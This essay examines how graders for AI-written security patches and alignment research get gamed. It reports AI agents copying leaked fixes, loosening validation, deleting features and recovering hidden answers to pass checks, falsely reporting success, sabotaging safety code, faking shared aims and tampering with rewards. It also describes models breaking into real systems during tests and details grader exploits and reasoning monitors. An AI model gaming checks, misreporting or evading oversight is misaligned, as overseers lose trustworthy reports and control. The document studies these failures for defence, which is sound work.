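A leaked solution doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups. During Xiaomi's training, models assigned to repair old bugs in open-source projects sometimes found the published fix online or in a newer release and copied it. The copied patch may be perfectly good for someone who only wants the bug fixed, but it is a bad pass in training because it rewards the model for finding the answer instead of working out the repair. Xiaomi removed many such leaks before its final run and gave no reward when its grader confirmed copying. Confirmed cases stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout, but this figure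 excludes any that the grader missed.

Other behaviors fell between a mistake and a shortcut. Models that Xiaomi trained on test results, without grading code quality, increasingly hid errors, changed settings to suit the evaluation and loosened input validation. These changes made passing more likely without necessarily breaking any test. Looser validation is especially risky in security work because it can introduce flaws like the one in `read_name`.

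## What makes a security verifier harder to game?

Prize money puts competitors under much the same pressure as a model in training, because anything the scoring accepts may be rewarded. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lists prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three teams in the August 2025 final. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the challenge with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Seven of the original 42 teams reached the final, where their systems had to find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenges based on real C and Java projects, including curl, Wireshark and Apache POI. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

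The scored challenges contained 63 known vulnerabilities, nearly all planted by the organizers. DARPA first reported 70 and later corrected the number to 63, matching the count in *SoK*, an analysis co-written by organizers and members of several teams, including the winner. The systems found 54 of the 63 and patched 43. In its article, DARPA says they patched 68 percent of the vulnerabilities they identified, but 43 is 68 percent of all 63 and 80 percent of the 54. DARPA's article counts 18 real, unplanned bugs, while *SoK* counts 25.

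### How the scoring dealt with empty claims

A proof-of-concept input earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Some challenges also came with a bug report from an analysis tool, and a correct verdict on whether the report was valid earned up to 1 point. A system could also earn a bonus for a bundle, which linked submissions about the same vulnerability. Inputs, patches and verdicts lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline.

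An input counted only if the organizers could reproduce the crash with their own harnesses. An invented debugger transcript like the one curl received would have scored nothing. Because the systems didn't write the harnesses, they also couldn't pass by supplying a stand-in for the function under test. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, since some bugs depend on what an earlier run left behind. One bug in systemd, a Linux system program, appeared only on the second run, and some teams' systems discarded valid inputs for that bug after trying them only once.

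A patch had to build and then stop every crashing input for the vulnerability it claimed to fix, including inputs from the other teams and the organizers. The patch that enlarges the buffer in `read_name` to 16 bytes would stop the crash from a nine-letter name but not the crash from another team's 200-letter name. The systems ran on isolated networks and couldn't see each other's inputs, so a rival's inputs served as held-out checks. The organizers introduced this rule partly for fairness, because in the semifinal a system could patch only what it had found itself, which disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but weak at finding bugs.

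The organizers then picked the smallest set of patches that together fixed everything, preferring narrow patches to broad ones. They counted the surplus patches as inaccurate, which penalized teams for submitting twenty versions of a fix in the hope that one would pass. A patch that failed the project's functional tests scored no points but didn't count as inaccurate, because developers don't always have a full set of tests to share.

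Five of the 13 bug reports that the systems had to judge were false, so a system that called every report valid would have been right eight times. The two systems that gave a verdict on all or nearly all of the reports, mainly by asking a language model, did hardly better, with 10 and nine right. Team Atlanta's system called a report valid only when it could match the report to a crash, but it still matched two of the false reports to real crashes.

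### Did the accuracy penalty deter guessing?

For each challenge, the organizers multiplied a team's points by an accuracy multiplier. If *r* is the share of the team's counted submissions that were accurate, the multiplier is

1 − (1 − *r*)^4.

| Accurate submissions (*r*) | Calculation | Multiplier | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 − 0.1^4 | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1 − 0.5^4 | 0.9375 | 6.25% |
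| 0.4 | 1 − 0.6^4 | 0.8704 | 12.96% |
| 0.2 | 1 − 0.8^4 | 0.5904 | 40.96% |

The fourth power makes the penalty tiny for a team that is usually right and severe for one that submits a lot of bad work.

Team Atlanta, which won, reports that 91.3 percent of its submissions were accurate, compared with 44.4 percent for Theori, which came third. Applied to each team's whole record, the formula gives 0.9999 for Team Atlanta and about 0.90 for Theori. The organizers applied it challenge by challenge, however, and *SoK* puts Theori's loss at 7.2 percent, or 16.3 points. Without penalties, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0. With them, it lost by 219.4 to 210.7 and fell from second place to third, which paid $1.5 million less. Team Atlanta, which scored 392.8 points, would have won either way, partly because the other two teams' systems stopped working before the end.

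Even with the multiplier, a single guess seldom lowers a team's expected score. Suppose a team has a correct input, patch and bundle for each of three vulnerabilities in one challenge, worth 36 points at full value. One wrong patch would reduce its accuracy to 0.9 and its score by less than a hundredth of a point. Since a correct patch is worth up to 6 points, a patch with a one percent chance of being right would be worth submitting.

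Guessing can also help a much less accurate team. A team with one correct input, one correct patch and three wrong submissions has 8 points and a multiplier of 0.8704, for a score of 6.96. Another wrong patch would lower the score to 6.42, while a correct one would raise it to about 13.1. Submitting a guess is therefore worthwhile if it has a better than 8 percent chance of being correct.

The teams nevertheless behaved as though accuracy mattered. Three systems could write patches for bugs they had not triggered, and all three limited and delayed such patches. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes and took its earlier success rate into account. Team Atlanta's system could also write such patches, but the team switched this ability off after a long debate and tests on its own benchmark. That gave up a chance at more correct patches, since Theori got three this way.

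Theori and the Fuzzing Brain team still had patch accuracies of only 32 and 23 percent. Their bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, which *SoK* attributes to features such as generating patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. If so, the low figures are weak evidence that the teams were willing to guess, and a harsher penalty wouldn't have prevented a fault they didn't know about.

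Bundles deterred guessing more strongly, because a single wrong link turned the bonus into a deduction. Guessing at links therefore raised a team's score only if most of the guesses were right. The teams mostly bundled patches with the inputs they had written them for, and 91 of 99 bundles were correct. Of the eight failures, only one was a real mismatch, and the other seven contained a patch that didn't work.

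The scoring was also more lenient than a maintainer would be, because repeated crashes didn't lower a system's accuracy. One system produced over 1,200 inputs for a single vulnerability before it ran out of resources, and in a project like curl, someone would have to sort through them.

### Wrong patches that passed every test

After the competition, *SoK* tested two simpler repair agents, Claude Code and a minimal agent built for security work, on all 63 vulnerabilities to learn how hard each was to fix. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and received the crashing inputs. Two reviewers then independently read the patches that built, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. They rejected 38 percent of Claude Code's patches, as noted earlier, and 26 of the minimal agent's 57 (46 percent).

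Some of these patches treated the symptom, such as by putting a fixed limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. Others changed the program's behavior in ways that no test covered. A patch for libavif, an image library, produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures because converting each pixel depends on its neighbors. A patch for systemd removed a line that released memory, which caused a memory leak. In Wireshark, a network traffic analyzer, the agents confused a packet's stated length with the length the program had verified, a mistake similar to the original one in `read_name`.

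Most competition systems did better, with accuracies of 84 percent for Team Atlanta's patches and 79 percent for Trail of Bits'. These figures aren't directly comparable with the reviewers' because the competition's scoring counted correct but surplus patches as inaccurate and didn't include a human check of whether accepted patches were right.

The more accurate systems generally made each patch pass more than one kind of check. They tested their patches against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model criticize its own fix. Shellphish's system, for example, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, and all 11 of the team's patches that counted were accurate. That sample is small, and a system that gets 24 percent of its patches wrong on average would still have about a one-in-20 chance of getting all 11 right.

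### Rules for building a grader

Two reports from November 2026 describe in detail the protections used for their graders of AI-written code. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark of 69 programming projects, each with five to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an open model on nearly a million automatically graded tasks. Neither report is mainly about security, but their graders have to run untrusted code, as does any grader of harnesses or patches.

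**Grading in a separate environment** guards against interference with the grader. Reflection takes only the agent's patch and applies it to a fresh copy of the project, so nothing else the agent changed can reach the grader. It also deletes the project's later history, which might contain the real fix. Zeng and colleagues copy the agent's files into a separate container, where the code can neither write the result nor read the expected answers. Isolation can't catch a shortcut that the tests permit, such as a patch that deletes a feature, because the patch behaves the same in a clean container.

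An agent's compiled program may not match its source code, so Zeng and colleagues recompile the source. They also give a score of zero if the build fails, the tests take too long, or fewer tests run than expected. Without such a rule, a grader that only checks for failures would pass a submission whose tests never ran.

**Held-out checks** make a verifier harder to game, because an agent that can see every test may fit its work to the tests. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 had to write a program that lays out web pages. It passed all the visible tests, including two on a feature called floats, even though its program sized floats incorrectly. The hidden tests included 22 on floats. When a task's official tests are public, Zeng and colleagues add altered versions whose answers the agent can't have seen.

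Hidden tests can be unfair if they check something that isn't in the instructions. When OpenAI had people review a sample of SWE-bench tasks, they flagged 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. Zeng and colleagues try to avoid this by deriving the instructions and the tests from the same document, such as a programming language's manual. Reflection used one AI agent to look for correct solutions that a task's tests would reject, and another to look for wrong solutions that the tests would accept. The second agent had to list the task's requirements before it saw the hidden tests, so the tests couldn't influence the list.

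**A verifier is harder to game when it combines checks that fail differently.** In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 patches were good, and the check passed 90 percent of good patches and 10 percent of bad ones. A second check with the same error rates adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes. If its mistakes are independent, 243 good patches and only seven bad ones pass both checks, so 97 percent of the accepted patches are good instead of 79 percent. However, the second check also rejects 27 more good patches. Real checks fall between these extremes. Meta's sequence of crash test, fuzzing and differential testing worked because each tested for a different fault.

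Reflection combines fixed tests with a separate judge model, which reads each patch that passes the tests and looks for signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, the attempt earns no more reward than a failed one. The judge can only take a reward away, so an agent that learned to fool it would still have to pass the tests. Reflection also monitors the agent's written reasoning for signs that it intends to cheat, but doesn't penalize what it finds there, since a penalty could teach the agent to hide its intentions.

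**A verifier is harder to game when the system can report failure.** If a task is impossible and the system must still submit a solution, it can pass only by cheating. Meta's repair generator sometimes put its model in roughly this position. In the AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, a system could submit nothing without lowering its accuracy.

Agents don't reliably take such a chance. Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 sort a sample of final messages from nine models, without showing it which model wrote each one. In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported success and mentioned no problem. In another 26 percent, it named a specific fault but stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left. Reports of success were barely informative, since the verifier failed 57 percent of the steps that agents described as complete, compared with 65 percent of all steps. Claude Opus 5.5 disclosed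 a problem in 68 percent of its failed steps, while no model from another company did so in more than 37 percent.

A developer who wants honest reports of failure therefore has to reward them, but a model can game that reward too. If saying "impossible" gets a higher reward than failing, the model may learn to say it about any difficult task. One remedy is to require evidence that a program can check, such as the name of a file that the task needs and the environment lacks.

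### One task in six

Many graders in use don't follow these rules. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an AI agent uses a computer's command line. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the instructions for each task but not the verifier's code, and told them to pass without solving the task. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 percent.

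A language model classified each passing attempt as a cheat or an honest solution. The researchers checked its verdicts for 49 of the tasks by hand and found no mistakes. The figure measures how many tasks these models could cheat on when told to, not how often an agent would cheat unprompted. A more capable or persistent model might be able to cheat on more tasks.

Zhong and colleagues then automated the repair of verifiers with three AI agents. The first tries to pass a task without doing it. If it succeeds, the second changes the verifier to reject that attempt. The third then tries to solve the task honestly, and the change stays only if the honest solution passes. The cycle repeats until the first agent gives up or the budget runs out. Fixes can be reused across tasks that share grading code.

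The attacker and the fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model. The researchers tested the results with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sometimes received descriptions of known exploits and sometimes had to find its own.

| Benchmark | Attempt | Passed the original verifier | Passed the hardened verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | The model's own attacks | 76% | 0% |
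| KernelBench | Honest solutions | 98% | 98%, after a correction |
| Terminal Bench | Known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | The model's own attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench | Honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

All the KernelBench tasks in this experiment share one verifier, so a fix found on one protects the rest. The 77 Terminal Bench tasks vary much more, and their hardened verifiers also rejected more honest work. If honest attempts and attacks were equally common, the honest share of the passes would rise from 66 to 80 percent, leaving a fifth of the accepted work fake.

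The correction to KernelBench is more important than it looks in the table. To save time, the researchers had replaced the honest agent with a single stored solution. That solution didn't use the standard method for submitting GPU code, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking that method. The final verifier rejected every attack, but also every honest solution. The researchers then had the fixer relax the two defenses responsible, after which the verifier accepted the honest solutions and still rejected every attack.

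The researchers then applied the same relaxation to earlier versions, with poor results on one. After five rounds, the strict verifier rejected all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks and all of its honest solutions. With the two defenses relaxed, it accepted 98 percent of the honest solutions but also 61 percent of the attacks. A low rate of successful attacks therefore means little without the acceptance rate for honest solutions.

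Excessive strictness also seems common in verifiers that models write from scratch. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating them, reports that the finished verifiers err mainly by rejecting correct solutions. Ray recommends fuzzing a verifier before training begins and comparing strict and permissive versions of it, which could reveal both correct solutions it rejects and incorrect ones it accepts.

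Some tasks can't have a sound verifier in their present form. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but nothing visible inside the container shows whether it did. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different environment.

### Should a verifier stay fixed?

There is a good case for simple, fixed checks. An input that reproduces a crash today will mean the same thing next year, provided the program and its build stay the same. Anyone can rerun it, and scores from different years remain comparable. Persuasive wording also can't change a fixed program's answer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, ranks execution-based checks above learned verifiers because a learned verifier is itself a model and can be gamed. Every change to a verifier can also introduce a new fault, as happened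 when the KernelBench verifier began rejecting all honest work.

*The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 study based on the Qwen models, reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that a verifier can only approximate what people want, and that training widens the gap by rewarding answers that pass the verifier but aren't what people want. A check can also stop being useful when nearly every answer passes. The study concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where "policy" means the model in training. Developers would therefore have to keep rebuilding their verifiers as models improve. In an online discussion of the paper, someone who appears to be one of its authors adds that each new hack is informative because it reveals a requirement that nobody had put into words.

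Reflection's experience supports this view. During training, its model kept finding new ways to earn rewards, and the company responded by updating the judge's instructions and removing tasks.

But the cases a verifier checks can change while its rule stays the same. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the rule that a patch must stop every crashing input stayed the same throughout the final, while the collection of inputs grew as the teams found more. Better bug-finding therefore made the test stricter for everyone's patches without anyone rewriting the verifier. This arrangement suits security work because new crashing inputs are easy to check and add. It fails when the rule leaves out part of the job, as with libavif, where no number of crashing inputs would have revealed the wrong colors in its pictures.

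It is also doubtful that patching verifiers can keep pace with new exploits, because each patch closes a gap that someone has already noticed. Agents now work for hours with many tools, so they have far more ways to go wrong than a test writer can list, and they are getting better at finding them. Automating the defense would still leave the defender at a disadvantage. A model in training learns from every verdict it receives, right or wrong, but the defender also needs to know whether a new trick counts as cheating, and in unclear cases only a person can decide that.

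Zhong and colleagues' results offer some evidence for both sides of this dispute. A weak model built defenses that stronger models couldn't get past on KernelBench, so a defender doesn't always have to be as capable as the attacker. But the attacker in the loop could read the verifier's code and was still finding new exploits when the researchers stopped after 14 rounds.

These tests are also much smaller than a training run. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 49 attacks of its own on the hardened KernelBench verifier, and all failed. By the same reasoning as for Regehr's compiler tests, its true success rate could still be as high as 6 percent. Reflection's model made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of training, so an exploit that occurred once in a million attempts would have earned a reward about 100 times.

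## Do the lessons carry over to alignment work that no program can grade?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and it produces many claims that no program can check. Whether the lessons from harnesses and patches help depends partly on the task, since some alignment tasks allow automated checks and others may not. It also depends on the model, because a model that behaves well when a verifier would catch it cheating may behave differently without one.

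In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, sort research tasks by how clearly anyone can tell success from failure. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have success criteria that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though people may still judge them well, as when they say whether a photo contains a bus. The researchers call fuzzy tasks hard to supervise when human judgment of them is systematically wrong, and argue that alignment research is full of such tasks.

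### A crash and three alignment results

| Result | What anyone can rerun | What to compare it with | How long an error could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash in `read_name` | The saved input, on the same build | The patched program | Seconds, for whether it crashes at all |
| A claim that a model is not deceptive | The test conversations | The truth, but not the model's private beliefs | Until the model deceives someone who notices |
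| An explanation of a network's internals | The network, with parts of it altered | Only the few networks whose workings researchers already know | Until someone tries an input that the explanation gets wrong |
| A research plan | Nothing, until someone carries it out | Expert opinion and finished projects | Hours to decades |

Deception is commonly defined as stating something the model knows to be false. A program can check whether a statement is false, but a false statement may be an honest mistake. Testers can ask the same question without any pressure to lie and treat the answer as the model's real belief, but this fails if the model has a reason to hide its belief both times. The model may also notice that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that gives its test the file name `scheming_test.py`, which the model under test can read. Nobody can safely give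 an advanced model the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does.

One confirmed lie would refute the claim that a model never lies, just as one crash refutes the claim that a program handles all input safely. But what matters most for alignment is establishing that a model doesn't lie, and testing can't establish that, just as fuzzing can't establish that a program will never crash.

An explanation of a network's internals is somewhat easier to test. If a researcher says that a pattern of activity represents whether a statement is true, she can alter the pattern and see whether the output changes as predicted. She can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity. If the probe is for the answers to logic puzzles, a program can supply the correct answers to check it against, but a probe for deceptive intent needs labeled examples of deceptive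 intent, which brings back the first problem.

Experts can judge a research plan before anyone carries it out, but their record is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light must travel through. Physicists gave it up only after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

Even a break-in recorded in a transcript can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet connection, but by mistake they had one. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Only in August did it notice that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic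 then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. That search was possible because an intrusion leaves addresses in the transcript, whereas a deceptive answer may leave no comparable trace.

### Will the checkable work come first?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, a computer can check many solutions at once, the result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He points out that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade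 had the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks.

If Wei is right, models will master the checkable parts of alignment well before the rest. They may also speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety. According to Bowkis and colleagues, a capabilities researcher trains a model, measures it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats, while an alignment researcher usually has only indirect measurements.

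One of Wei's examples shows a weakness in his argument. He says a website like Instagram takes a team years to write, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can verify that the photos load, but not that strangers are unable to read her private messages. Patches have the same problem, since many that stop a crash leave the bug in place or break something else. Wei's fourth property, that the check tracks quality, excludes such cases, but his law then covers far fewer tasks than his examples suggest. Developers also often learn that a check tracks quality badly only when a model exploits it.

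A task isn't hopeless just because no program can grade it, either. Models write well, though no fixed check can grade an essay. Bowkis and colleagues say this is because people judge writing reliably enough for models to train on their judgments. A task needs a reliable judge, which doesn't have to be a program, though a program costs the least to run.

In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which experiments can test, from conceptual research, which rests mainly on argument. He hopes that AI systems can do much of the empirical work first, and that the results will make it safer to trust them with the conceptual work. For example, if researchers understood well how training on one task changes behavior on another, they could train a model on checkable tasks and predict how it would do on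 uncheckable ones.

Bowkis and colleagues, whose account of automated research draws partly on Carlsmith's, doubt that the early stage is as easy to check as it looks. Even in an automated search for bad behavior, which seems well defined, someone has to decide which behavior to look for, how to set up the situation and how to read the transcript. Mistakes in those decisions could make a dangerous model look safe even without sabotage. Human reviewers, like a verifier with a gap, miss some mistakes, and training on their approval makes the problem worse because it removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they don't.

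Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers make mistakes too, but expect AI researchers' mistakes to be harder to spot because they look unfamiliar, occur in greater numbers and recur across copies of the same model. They don't measure how much harder. Their evidence from current models is about cruder faults, many of which people can still catch fairly easily. On impossible coding tasks, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples.

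### An alignment problem with a score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents an alignment problem that a program can score. The agents had to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system whose work people can't grade. In the main task, the strong model had to tell which of two chat replies was better. The score is the performance gap recovered:

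(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The teacher is the weak model's accuracy, the student is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If these were 60, 75 and 80 percent, the score would be 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings and code, reached 0.97 in five more days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

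The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some found patterns in the data that gave away the answers without the weak model's help. Others selected lucky runs, or used the scoring service to recover hidden answers. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found another. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, says the team detected and disqualified these entries. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so even legitimate entries benefited from picking the best of many tries, which probably accounts for some of the 0.97.

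The methods worked unevenly in other settings. The best one scored 0.94 on judging math answers and 0.47 on judging code, about double the human result. Another scored 0.75 on math but made results on code worse. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it gained half a percentage point, which could easily be noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but in the technical account it is one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may never have been tested on the production system.

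One kind of held-out check also failed to catch the agents' shortcuts. For math and coding, the researchers had set aside harder problems of the same type, but methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well because the harder problems had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a stricter version built in August. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten faults out of small open models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents submitted trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw the test questions. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on them. A method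 that closed 90 percent of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark and 10 percent on another would have an arithmetic mean of 50 percent but a geometric mean of √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30 percent. A method that failed to improve one of the benchmarks would score zero.

In another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the best methods closed between 26 percent (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten faults, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to Petri, an audit in which a language model invents situations that might provoke bad behavior.

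The version with the bolder title says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The other version rightly drops this phrase, since language models graded some of the benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The true number may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating. The count would miss any cheating that the model failed to recognize in all three roles.

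In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours it had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The agent was optimizing its results on a Petri audit, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

### Does cheating spread?

An agent that games a research score wastes time and may mislead its users. More seriously, learning to cheat may change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks.

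Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes an experiment on a model that had not yet had safety training. The researchers told the model about ways to cheat on coding tests and trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 percent of the time. The training had not directly rewarded any of these other behaviors.

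Ordinary safety training, which used chat-style conversations, made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting all worked better. Inoculation prompting told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its other misconduct mostly disappeared. Evidently, cheating had led to other misconduct mainly because it implied a willingness to break rules in general, which cheating with permission does not.

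The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks with known weaknesses, so the experiment shows that the spread can happen but not how often it does. The earlier *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) found a weaker effect. After models learned to game a series of simpler tasks, they occasionally tampered with their own reward without having been trained to do so. Training them out of the simpler gaming made the tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

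For someone training a model to write harnesses, a gap in the verifier could therefore do more damage than the bad harnesses it lets through.

### When a reward teaches bluffing

Rewarding a model for claims that nobody can check can also make it dishonest. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a case close to security work. A model reads a short program and answers either "buggy", with an input that exposes the bug, or "correct". A computer can confirm the first answer by running the program on that input. Tests can't confirm the second, so answering "correct" always earns the reward, even when the program has a bug.

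Let the unchecked answer pay *b*, let a confirmed bug pay *r*, and let *p* be the chance that the model's input really exposes the bug. A bluff earns *b*, and an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. Honesty should therefore survive training if

*pr* / *b* > 1.

One of their models succeeded 73.5 percent of the time. If a confirmed bug and a bluff each earn 1 point, bluffing has the higher expected score, and honesty becomes the better choice only when a confirmed bug earns more than about 1.36 points.

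Programs that really are correct complicate this. On those, "correct" is the right answer and the only one that pays, so training makes the model more likely to say it, and the change carries over to buggy programs. The condition for a training step to increase honesty becomes

*p̃r* / *b* > 1 + *κ*,

where *κ* measures this extra pull and *p̃* is a version of *p* that gives more weight to the programs on which the model still wavers. The pull is strong at first. It fades once the model answers "correct" on nearly all the correct programs, because a group of identical answers teaches it nothing. Runs just above the threshold therefore drift toward bluffing before they recover, on code almost completely.

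Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simpler condition on small models, with up to about 4 billion parameters, using program checking, logic puzzles and math problems where the model could say "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended in constant bluffing. Slightly below 1, the result depended on whether the rewards came from a real checker. In one comparison on the logic puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95, four runs got rewards from a real checker and four got random rewards for honest attempts, at the rate the model would have earned at the start. All four runs with the real checker recovered, ending between 68 and 85 percent honest, and all four with random rewards collapsed. With a real checker the model gets better at honest attempts, which raises *p*, and the run can recover if this happens before bluffs replace those attempts.

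This suggests giving a large reward for honest attempts at first and reducing it once the model has improved. On harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, three runs with this schedule stayed at least 67 percent honest, while runs that used that ratio from the start were at most 47 percent honest after 160 steps.

In one setting, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe before the model learned to bluff. After honesty collapsed, the probe could still recover the right answer from the model's internal activity. The model apparently still encoded the answer but no longer reported it, which is better evidence of bluffing than wrong answers alone.

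Automated auditing of AI models has the same asymmetry. Others can examine a transcript in which a model lies, but "I found no deception", like the answer "correct", gives them no comparable evidence to examine. If developers reward an auditing model equally for either result, they may train it to stop looking for deception.

### Does honesty spread?

If bad habits can spread, good ones might too, and some evidence suggests that they do within narrow limits. Chen and colleagues' agents found methods that reduced deception on a benchmark and in audits, neither of which was used in training. The improvement carried over only when the agents optimized several different benchmarks rather than one. Chen and colleagues also warn that fixing one fault can worsen another, which is why the Opus 4.8 experiment rejected any training data that had this effect.

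Anthropic's 2025 experiment supports the same conclusion. Chat-style safety training improved behavior in other chats, but not in agentic work.

Sometimes only the outward form of honesty spreads. Bottman and Oblomkov raised the ratio to 3, so that exposing a bug earned a far larger reward than the unchecked answer. Their two code models then called only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs correct. The larger reward had taught them to say "buggy" even about sound code, which a maintainer who has sorted through invented vulnerability reports would hardly call honest.

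None of these experiments trains a model on checkable security work and then measures its honesty on research that nobody can check. Until one does, it is safer to assume that a model's good record with a verifier applies only to tasks like those the verifier covered.

### Which lessons need a crash?

Some precautions from security work carry over with little change. Other researchers can rerun an alignment experiment if they have the model, the data and the code, and they may find that the result was lucky or the scoring was wrong. Held-out tests carry over too, though Wen and colleagues' experience shows that they have to differ from the original tests in more than difficulty. Researchers can also commit themselves before they see a result, as Chen and colleagues' agents did when they had to write a short paper on each method before testing it and couldn't change the paper afterward.

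Stating what a passing result doesn't show may matter even more in alignment work. Most engineers know that a harness can compile and still be useless, but people can easily mistake "the model passed our deception tests" for "the model is honest."

Other lessons depend on having a fact outside the verifier to check against. The AI Cyber Challenge could make its patch test stricter as teams found more crashing inputs, because running each new input showed whether it crashed the program. No such test can confirm a new example of supposed deception, so people have to argue about whether it belongs in the collection. Hardening a verifier automatically also requires honest solutions that are known to be correct.

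The arithmetic of clean runs changes as well. The limit of about 3/*n* on a compiler's failure rate after *n* clean tests assumes that any wrong output would have shown up. If a search detects only a share *d* of the incidents it looks for, the limit rises to

3 / (*nd*).

Suppose someone searches 10,000 conversations for deception and finds none. If the search catches every case, the rate of deception is probably below 0.03 percent. If it catches one case in ten, the rate is probably below 0.3 percent. If the model avoids exactly the answers that the search recognizes, the search may catch almost nothing, and no number of clean conversations would show that deception is rare. Researchers can estimate the share of deceptive conversations the search catches by training models to deceive and measuring how many of their lies it finds, but a model that learned to deceive by itself may deceive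 in different ways.

### A judgment about Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on evidence like this to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or habits that conflict with what people want. One of its eight main claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout its behavior without Anthropic knowing. Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each of these claims is only that the danger is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

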